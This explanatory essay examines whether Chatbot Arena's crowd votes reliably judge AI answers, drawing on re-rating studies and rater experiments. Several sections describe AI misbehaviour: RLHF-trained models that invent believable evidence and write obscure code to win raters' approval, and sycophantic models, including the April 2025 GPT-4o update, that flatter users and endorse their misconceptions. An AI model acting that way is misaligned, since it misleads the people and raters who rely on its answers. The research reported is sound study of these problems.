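The best support for the crowd's votes comes from programming. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a voting site where people can run the code that models write. To check the votes, the researchers randomly picked 470 of about 4,700 multi-turn conversations. Two programmers with more than five years of experience ran every program, tried out the results and cast their own votes without seeing the original choice. They had up to ten minutes for each comparison.

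The two experts agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. On average, an expert was as likely to agree with an ordinary voter as with the other expert. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as Fleiss' kappa does, and equals 1 when judges always agree. It was 0.61 and 0.72 between each expert and the voters, and 0.67 between the two experts. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreements mainly to different ways of trying out the programs.

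The voters in this sample had stayed for several rounds of conversation, so they may have been more patient than most. People who visit a site for comparing code presumably also know more about programming than the general public. Even so, the result fits the idea that voters judge well when they can see whether an answer works.

No such test exists for most questions about history or medicine, so an expert checking votes on them has to know the specific subject. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a voting site for questions about the scientific literature, reports that reviewers checked a sample of users' votes and in 17 cases could not judge the relevance of the answers because they did not know the subject. The researchers still considered the votes reliable overall.

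*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a small experiment on the same problem. Experts judged the relevance of material in long AI-written reports, then saw where an AI model's judgements differed and could keep their own or switch to the model's. Experts whose field matched the topic less closely switched more often, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Switching may be sensible for these experts, but their verdicts then partly reflect the model's reasoning.

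This also complicates the founders' test, which may measure the value of checking answers more than the value of expertise. Arena's questions range from plant biology to advice for start-up founders, and no two graduate students could be experts in all of them. The students differed from ordinary visitors mainly in that they spent several minutes on each battle and looked things up.

### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

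Surge AI gave a far harsher estimate. The company, which sells human ratings, including those of experts, to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

It gives two examples. In one, a visitor asked about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer placed the line at Dorothy's first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cook who swapped them would have either nearly twice or about half the batter the pan needed. Both visitors could have checked the answer in a few minutes but apparently did not.

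Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them again or whether those people knew which answer had won. It also doesn't report how it treated ties. If every vote and every review named a winner, reviewers would disagree with random votes half the time, so a 52% disagreement rate would mean that the votes contained no useful information. If reviewers could also declare a tie or reject both answers, some disagreements could be as minor as a reviewer declaring a tie where the voter slightly preferred one answer.

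Typical Arena votes are very likely better than coin tosses. If they weren't, every model would win about half its battles, but visitors chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81% of the time. Frequent disagreement would be less surprising among today's leading models, whose win rates against one another are close to 50%. Surge may have drawn its sample from such battles or looked for votes that seemed suspicious.

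Surge also has a commercial reason to discredit free votes, since it sells the alternative. Its figure may still be correct, but nobody can check it without a description of the method. Its claim that visitors skim for two seconds before they vote can't be checked either, because Surge gives no measurements. The two examples still show that plainly wrong answers sometimes win on questions with a definite answer, but how often this happens is unknown.

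### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations should help uninformed voters most, because a reader who knows nothing about a subject can still open the source and see whether it supports the answer. Miroyan and colleagues, who include several of Arena's founders, examined whether voters did this, using about 12,600 votes on 13 models that search the web, collected over seven weeks in spring 2025.

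The researchers used the same technique as style control and found that answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209. They then took about 800 conversations and had an AI model break each answer into separate claims. For each claim with a citation, the model read the cited web page and classified it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant.

Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the scale used for style control, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind of citation would win about 57% of its battles against an equally strong model. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that voters do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and that the presence of a source may be enough to sway them.

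This is some of the best evidence that voters rely on signs of reliability without checking them. Checking is laborious, since the average answer to a factual lookup cited 5.7 sources. But the researchers stress that their analysis is purely correlational. Longer answers make more claims and so tend to have more citations of every kind, so length may explain part of the effect. A claim with an irrelevant citation may also still be true. Some of the sources counted as irrelevant were loosely related to the claim or supported a slightly different version of it.

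Another experiment in the same paper is more favourable to the voters. The researchers entered two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the main site, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations so that they could not influence votes. Over 544 battles the two did about equally well, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the other and 245 ties. On factual lookups, however, voters tended to prefer the version with search, even though they could not see its citations.

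Miroyan and colleagues report that the answers based on web searches typically contained precise figures, dates, names and technical terms. Visitors may have voted for these answers because they recognized better information, or because the detail looked precise, whether or not it was correct. Fact-checking the answers in those battles would show which.

### Who knows what the question meant

Miroyan and colleagues also had three experts judge 100 battles that users had already voted on. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. With so few battles, the true agreement rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

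The researchers are not troubled by this number because they don't treat the voter's choice as the correct answer. They argue that only the person who wrote the question knows what they meant by it. Someone who asks for a good laptop may have a budget they forgot to mention, in which case an outside expert who prefers the answer with the faster machine has misunderstood the request. By this argument, some of the disagreement in every re-rating study comes from experts' mistakes.

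Voters know what they wanted from their own questions, which helps them judge recommendations but does less to help them judge facts. The person who asked whether two cake pans were the same size knew exactly what they wanted to find out, but that didn't help them judge the answer. An expert can also allow for an unclear question by accepting either answer when both would suit some plausible reader. A re-rating study would be more informative if it separated disagreements about facts from disagreements about what the voter wanted. LMSYS mentioned both kinds in the founders' 2024 paper but did not count them, and the paper's examples of disputed battles show only differences of taste.

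### The founders' case against relying on experts

Arena's founders have also defended letting everyone vote. According to ZDNet Korea's summary of *Gaming the Arena* (Hind, 2025), co-founder Ion Stoica said that the team had asked experts to evaluate answers, but nearly all had declined for lack of time. The team had also considered AI judges, but found that they favoured long answers and struggled with mathematics and reasoning.

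Angelopoulos made a more principled case. According to ZDNet Korea, he said the world is turning against the idea of experts as the final judges of everything, and that people without a doctorate can have valuable opinions. The founders also discussed this theme in *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that is an investor in Arena. One of the topics was why benchmarks that rely only on experts are "no longer enough".

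Angelopoulos is right that a doctorate is the wrong test of whether someone can judge an answer. A nurse may know the safe dose of a drug better than a professor of physics, and the voters on BigCodeArena matched experienced programmers without anyone asking for their qualifications. But the objection concerns anyone, with or without a degree, who asks about something they don't know and has no practical way to check the answer. That includes professors outside their own field.

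Stoica's point about time is a good reason not to have experts judge every battle, but a much weaker reason not to have them judge a sample. At four minutes each, checking the 82 million votes that Arena had collected by June 2026 would take about 5.5 million hours. Two experts could each judge 2,000 battles in about 130 hours, though the longer answers of current models might take more time. A company with annualized revenue above $100 million can pay for that, and the results would give an estimate of k for the models that now lead the ranking, separately for medicine, law and other subjects in which mistakes have serious consequences.

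## Raters tested on answers known to be right or wrong

When an expert disagrees with a vote on Arena, either the expert or the voter may be wrong. Several research groups have avoided this problem by testing raters on answers whose errors they knew in advance, either because they had planted the errors or because the questions had established answers. The best-known of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so they are now better evidence about readers than about chatbots.

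### Planted errors

In 2023 Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress. They left out mathematics, programming and creative writing so that anyone could judge the answers. One version was correct and about 100 words long. Others contained minor factual errors, major factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and each kind also came in a 50-word version. They read all the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had not made the requested mistakes.

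The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Raters saw two versions side by side and chose the better one or a tie. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, 377 workers judged 5,280 pairings. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of them. The AI models GPT-4 and Claude-1 also acted as judges.

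Wu and Aji published the results as Elo ratings. The table converts these into the share of votes that a correct answer would win against a 100-word answer with several major errors, counting a tie as half a vote.

| Correct answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, no mistakes | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| 50 words, no mistakes | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |
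| 100 words, bad grammar | 49% | 78% | 37% | 39% |

The crowd only slightly preferred a correct answer to a badly wrong one of the same length, and preferred the wrong one when the correct answer was half as long. The experts favoured the correct answer in all three cases, though their percentages are rough because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. Wu and Aji write in their abstract that raters treated factual errors more leniently than short answers or bad grammar. The crowd did treat major errors more leniently than short answers, but only barely more leniently than bad grammar. The experts did not treat major errors more leniently than either.

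These figures give a rough estimate of k, the share of workers who were informed. If informed workers always chose the correct answer and the others guessed, 59% correct choices implies a k of about 19%. If k was the same when the correct answer was short, the other workers must have chosen it only 29% of the time. In that case, their votes were biased towards longer answers as well as noisy.

Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain such a low k, since people can doubt that ten cups of coffee relieve stress without medical training. Many workers probably didn't read closely. The site made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but two 100-word answers take about 50 seconds to read at an ordinary pace.

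Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this did not help the crowd much. Even on accuracy alone, workers' votes gave correct short answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors a rating of 955. With that difference, the correct answers would be expected to win 51% of votes against the flawed ones.

As the table shows, both AI judges had preferred answers with major factual errors to answers with bad grammar. GPT-4 did considerably better when it judged accuracy alone, rating the ungrammatical but correct answers at 1018 and those with major errors at 794. However, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that style still affects AI judges' assessments when the same research idea is presented in different styles.

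### When only the facts differ

Raters pick the correct answer more often when the two answers are equally well presented. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long factual answers and changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one answer from each pair, while trying to preserve its style. Three people judged each pair. When they named a winner, they chose the answer without the planted errors 76.8% of the time.

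This result is better than the Mechanical Turk workers' 59%, even though many of the errors were much less obvious than advice to drink ten cups of coffee. If the raters who missed the errors guessed, k was about 54%. That probably overstates k across all the pairs, because the figure excludes ties, and a rater who notices no error has good reason to call a tie.

Even voters this skilled may rank two strong models incorrectly. In the earlier example, where model A alone was right in 6% of battles and model B alone in 4%, they would pick A in 50.5% of all battles. The same slight preference for B's style would lower A's share to 49.6% and rank B first, even though it is less accurate.

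### A confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether raters miss more mistakes when an answer sounds confident. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and the models wrote some answers with no added instruction. The tasks were summarizing news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things.

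Paid workers from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, looked for errors in 1,500 answers, two at a time. The researchers told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, and also checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
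| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. If every error the workers marked was real, they caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers but only about one in eleven in assertive ones. These proportions are approximate because the workers and researchers did not check the same set of answers.

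The crowd's figures are more reliable than the researchers', which come from only about 50 or 60 answers for each tone, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers may really have contained fewer errors, since they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, but that would make it harder to explain why the crowd marked more errors in them than in ordinary answers.

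The workers had little time to check facts as instructed. They earned 60 pence per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. They also struggled to separate accuracy from their general impression. In an earlier part of the study, they marked answers that belonged to a different question as less factual, although an irrelevant statement can be true.

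Factual errors also had little influence on overall quality scores. A separate group of workers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assured.

### How training can reward looking right

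Developers also use preference ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process doesn't penalize mistakes that raters regularly miss.

Suppose a model gives the right answer in a share r of cases. Raters approve a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Its overall approval is then

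r × a + (1 − r) × b

Training can raise approval by making more answers right or by making wrong ones more convincing. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 70% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. Raising accuracy by ten percentage points adds only 2.5 points to overall approval, while raising the approval rate for wrong answers by ten points adds five. With careful raters, who approve 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the same gain in accuracy adds nine points. If raters cannot tell right from wrong at all, they approve both at the same rate, and greater accuracy does not raise approval.

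Hosking and colleagues saw a possible sign of this effect. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere that received the same quality scores. But the two models differed in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

### Readers and programmers with a few minutes per answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, on tasks with known solutions.

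In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would finish only about a fifth of a passage in three minutes, so most raters would have had to search for the relevant lines or rely on the model's argument.

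In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it on their own test cases.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one that had learned from about 38,700 comparisons by Arena's visitors. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. They based this choice on a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

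After training, raters approved more answers, but the models' accuracy barely changed. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with the Arena-based reward, 6.0 with the other reading reward and 14.3 in programming. The table shows how often raters reached the wrong verdict overall and how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
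|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from judged arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the increase. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. In the second reading setting, raters were wrong more than half the time.

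Wen and colleagues read the raters' comments to find out what had persuaded them. After training, the reading models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. One rater agreed with a wrong answer about open-access publishing and cited its made-up economic statistics as the reason. The trained programming model wrote tangled code. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the rater easily found its mistake because the code was clearly organized.

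The researchers also trained models with rewards only for correct answers or programs that passed every official test. Accuracy then improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than further training itself, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### Faults in the training

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on how typical that training was. They inspected the code and found that the reading model had usually received only the start of the passage, fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer, so the reading model could hardly learn to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could not have identified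 a correct answer.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena-based reading experiment with the full passage available to both models. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. In the original experiment, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance with two options. With these changes, it rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

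The original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check long texts. That fairly describes many raters, but the paper presented its training as a standard procedure and did not mention the missing passages. A developer who wanted a useful model would not normally withhold the text the questions are about.

The re-examination weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The measurements on people still stand, because the raters had the whole passage and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues had no human raters, so they could not show that the corrected model was less misleading. A model that is right 72% of the time may still argue persuasively for its wrong answers. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, where the fault was milder and cut short about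 a third of the problem descriptions.

Another approach is to ask for ratings after people know how the advice turned out, rather than immediately, as Arena does. *RLHS* (2025) describes an experiment in which people shopped with a chatbot's help, rated it, learned what they had bought and decided whether to keep it. One chatbot was trained on immediate ratings and the other on simulated ratings that took later consequences into account. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored marginally higher on immediate satisfaction.

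### How the experiments differ from a battle

The conditions of these experiments differ from those on Arena in ways that could make its visitors better or worse judges.

| | Wu and Aji | Hosking and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Paid crowd workers and experts | Paid crowd workers | Paid and screened readers and programmers | Volunteers |
| Answers shown | Two | Two | One | Two |
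| Question | Assigned | Assigned | Assigned | Visitor's own |
| Time | At least 20 seconds | No stated limit | At most 3 or 10 minutes | No limit |
| Task | Choose the better answer | Mark errors or rate quality | Decide what is correct | Choose the preferred answer |

Payment can make raters more or less careful. Raters who are paid a fixed amount per comparison earn more by rushing, which may partly explain the poor results on Mechanical Turk. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, after dismissing applicants who blindly agreed with the model. Most of Arena's visitors are neither paid for accuracy nor screened this way, so Wen's raters probably didn't miss errors because they were unusually careless.

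Showing two answers should help, because readers can tell that one must be wrong if they contradict each other. Wen's readers saw both options but an argument for only one. They would probably have accepted fewer wrong answers if they had also seen a good argument for the right option, so the figures of 65% and 70% should not be applied to battles. But the crowd workers in the other two experiments also saw two answers, so a second answer doesn't guarantee a correct judgment. It can even make AI judges worse, though this may not be true of people. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tested models on true and false answers to science questions from Reddit. GPT-4o's F1 score, which reaches 1 when a judge flags every false answer and no true ones, fell from 0.67 on single answers to 0.53 on answers side by side.

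How well visitors can judge answers to their own questions depends on why they ask. A programmer who tests the models with an already solved problem knows more than Wen's students did, while a person asking about an unfamiliar illness knows less than Wen's readers, who had the text containing the answer. Visitors also care more about their own questions than paid workers do about assigned ones, so they may read the answers more closely.

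The time limit matters less than it might seem to, because Arena's visitors may vote quickly even without one. Wen and colleagues suggest that such users often spend only about a minute, though they offer no measurements. The graduate students who fact-checked Arena battles for its founders needed three to five minutes per battle. If most visitors vote faster than that, they are not checking facts thoroughly either. But they usually have much less to read than a 3,700-word passage, so a minute may be enough for a simple question.

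Hosking's workers missed most factual errors even though their task was to find them. Arena visitors are probably even less likely to notice mistakes, because they are asked only which answer they prefer. A visitor who notices a wrong date may still vote for that answer because the rest of it is more useful, and that can be a reasonable choice.

Wu and Aji's experiment differs from Arena most in the errors raters saw. Ten of the twelve versions of every answer were deliberately flawed, and the worst had about three major errors per 100 words. Today's leading models rarely give advice that bad, and their mistakes are probably harder to see. The preference for length and confidence is likely to carry over to Arena, because it appeared among raters comparing two answers on everyday subjects. The percentages are unlikely to carry over, because they depend on how many errors the answers contain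 and how obvious those errors are.

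## Whether flattery can beat honesty in a vote

A confident tone may sway anyone who reads an answer, while flattery works on the user whose beliefs, conduct or work the answer praises. On Arena that user is also the voter, so critics expect sycophantic models to win votes from people whom an honest model would correct. Whether they do depends on how many voters see through the flattery and how often users bring up something a model could flatter.

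### The condition for flattery to win

Take a battle in which the user has stated a mistaken belief, one answer corrects it and the other agrees with it. Suppose that informed voters, a share k of the total, always pick the honest answer, and that everyone else picks the flattering one with probability s. The flattering answer wins a majority if

(1 − k) × s > 1/2

If k is 30% and s is 80%, the flattering answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the votes. The honest one gets 44%, which puts it about 42 rating points behind. The table shows how strongly the uninformed voters must favour flattery for it to win.

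| Informed share (k) | Flattery wins if s is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% or more | Flattery cannot win |

Most requests offer little opportunity for flattery, since someone who asks for a list of film titles usually hasn't expressed an opinion. If only one battle in ten offers that opportunity and the two models are otherwise even, the honest model in the example wins 49.4% of all its battles, and its deficit shrinks to about 4 points.

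One in ten is a guess, but two sources help to check it. According to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), personal development, health and daily life together account for 10.5% of the topic labels on users' prompts on the French government's voting site. Topic is a rough guide, because a question about vitamins may contain no opinion to agree with, and a user can attach a mistaken opinion to a question about physics.

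*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides a more direct count. In a sample of up to 50,000 Arena battles, it found 12,759 in which the user had made at least one claim, so at least a quarter of the battles gave the models something to agree with. If a quarter offered a chance to flatter, the honest model would trail by about 10 points. The realistic deficit is smaller, because many of those claims were true and agreeing with a true claim isn't flattery. But even a 4-point deficit can move a model down a place when ratings are close.

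### What the condition leaves out

The condition's main limitation is that it treats k and s as fixed. Seeing both answers side by side may expose the flattery. Someone who believes that the sun looks yellow from space has no reason to doubt that answer when it appears alone, but may check it if a second answer explains that the sun looks white. In the example with k at 30% and s at 80%, the honest answer wins if seeing both answers leads just 11% of the uninformed voters to find out the truth.

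Comparing answers side by side can also favor the flattering one, because a correction may seem colder next to a warm answer than it would alone. An honest model can avoid losing some of these votes by correcting people tactfully.

Some voters fit neither of the two groups. A writer who knows that their poem is weak may still enjoy the praise and vote for it, and someone who cannot judge the poem may distrust an answer that calls it a masterpiece. For many personal questions, such as whether the user treated a sister fairly, nobody can look up the right answer. Much of the research on how people react to flattery concerns such questions, for which k is hardest to define.

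### Persuasive agreement against correction

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the simpler case of factual mistakes. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, collected 266 misconceptions from a set of trick questions, a podcast about health myths and GPT-4. In each conversation, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers then compared a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception with either a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right," or a truthful explanation of why the belief was wrong.

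They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on Anthropic's Claude 2's estimate of how likely each was to be true. The easiest level included the belief that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included the belief that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States.

One judge was the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Its training data came partly from people's choices and partly from an AI model's. It scored the flattering answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to flattery, but at the hardest level it chose the flattering answer 45% of the time.

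The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for flattery, because it comes from comparing a full paragraph of argument with a single curt sentence. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer and suggests that an honest answer needs to give reasons, and that reasons help less when the mistake is hard to recognize.

Crowd workers also compared the flattering answers with the explained corrections. Five people judged each pair, for 1,330 judgements in all. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but did so less reliably on harder misconceptions. This means that (1 − k) × s, the quantity in the condition, stayed below one half for most of the misconceptions, even though the workers were told not to look anything up.

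The flattering answers were probably more convincing than ordinary sycophantic ones, because the researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. But the workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs. Sharma and colleagues expected this to make them more reliable than believers would be, so Arena's visitors might choose flattery more often when they hold such beliefs.

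The difficulty levels are also imprecise. Claude 2 gave 84% of the misconceptions less than a 5% chance of being true, so most of the levels separate beliefs it rated very unlikely. The hardest level includes some debatable statements, such as the claim that processed food has made human diets worse. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true, so a worker who agreed with one of those was not necessarily wrong.

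"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looks for signs of flattery in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowd workers for training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, friendly or concise they were. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer the worker had chosen. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of winning by more than about six percentage points.

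### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI discovered the risk of relying on users' immediate reactions when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

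OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and user approval. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

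The evidence that OpenAI had before the release pointed in different directions.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Tests designed to detect sycophancy before a release | None |

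The experts did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update when the measurements looked good. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The trial also gives some evidence on whether direct comparison exposes flattery, because OpenAI's user trials measure preferences between two answers shown side by side, as well as thumbs-up rates and patterns of use. OpenAI did not publish the side-by-side results separately, so they may have been worse than the rest. But if they did expose the flattery, they did not do so clearly enough to stop the release.

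OpenAI monitored the model for two days, including users' feedback, and had concluded by Sunday that its behaviour fell short. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". This diagnosis matters for Arena because most of its votes come after a single question, long before the user could discover that the advice was bad or tire of the praise.

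OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release even when user trials went well. It planned to add an optional trial phase for volunteers and to give more weight to experts' impressions.

The company also planned to let users personalize ChatGPT more, which could work against these measures. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, 14 models endorsed mistaken or doubtful claims an average of seven percentage points more often. Battles in which the models have no information about the voter would not show this effect.

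OpenAI's account is good evidence that users' approval and experts' judgement can diverge, because the company was admitting its own mistake. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI published no figures, changed several things at once and could not say how much the thumbs data contributed. A thumbs-up also differs from a preference vote, because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative.

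### Where models learn to flatter

Even if voters reward flattery, a model may have learned it from another source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. It measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions and protected a user's self-image.

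After learning from example answers, and before any training on preferences, the models already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as those they had after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the others. The largest later rise, of 11.7 points, came in one model's final training stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

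These results make it unlikely that human preferences caused most of the sycophancy in these three models. They don't show that voters dislike flattery, since Yang and colleagues measured models and had no voters. A developer could also still add sycophancy later by giving users' approval too much weight, as OpenAI believes it did.

AI judges can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose marking criteria stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The trained model endorsed mistaken or doubtful claims about three percentage points more often than when the criteria played down those values. They deliberately chose values likely to encourage flattery, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but doesn't establish that it is typical.

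### How flattering advice affects people

The clearest evidence that people like flattering advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models sided with users. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases, although the community had judged every writer to be in the wrong.

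Two experiments then tested the effect of such answers. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of one of four Reddit posts and read an AI answer that either took the writer's side or blamed the writer. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and morally unacceptable.

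The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were among people who received the flattering version.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
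| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Willingness to repair the relationship meant that participants agreed they should apologize, do something to improve matters or change their own behaviour. The flattering version mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain some of the drop in willingness. Cheng and colleagues measured only what people intended, so the effect on actual apologies is unknown.

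Many participants didn't recognize the flattery. People described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. This would keep s high in a vote, since a voter who mistakes agreement for impartiality has no reason to discount it.

However, the experiments did not compare flattery with ordinary honesty. In the live study, the alternative was a model that condemned users whatever had happened. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some people given the critical version had probably done little wrong, and their lower ratings may partly reflect unfair criticism. Each person also saw only one version, so these experiments can't show whether people would have noticed the flattery if they had compared the two.

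### When people can compare

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to the conditions of a battle in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 people to describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked afterwards which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance.

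If people's preferences are consistent, anyone who ranks the flattering version first would also choose it over either rival in a two-way battle. It would then win at least 54.6% of those battles, a lead of at least 32 Elo points on questions like these. Most people evidently still preferred the flattering version after trying the alternatives.

The reasons people gave for choosing the flattering version suggest that they didn't mistake flattery for better advice. They were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often called its advice objective. A vote for the flattering version may therefore accurately reflect what the person enjoyed but be a poor guide to which advice was best.

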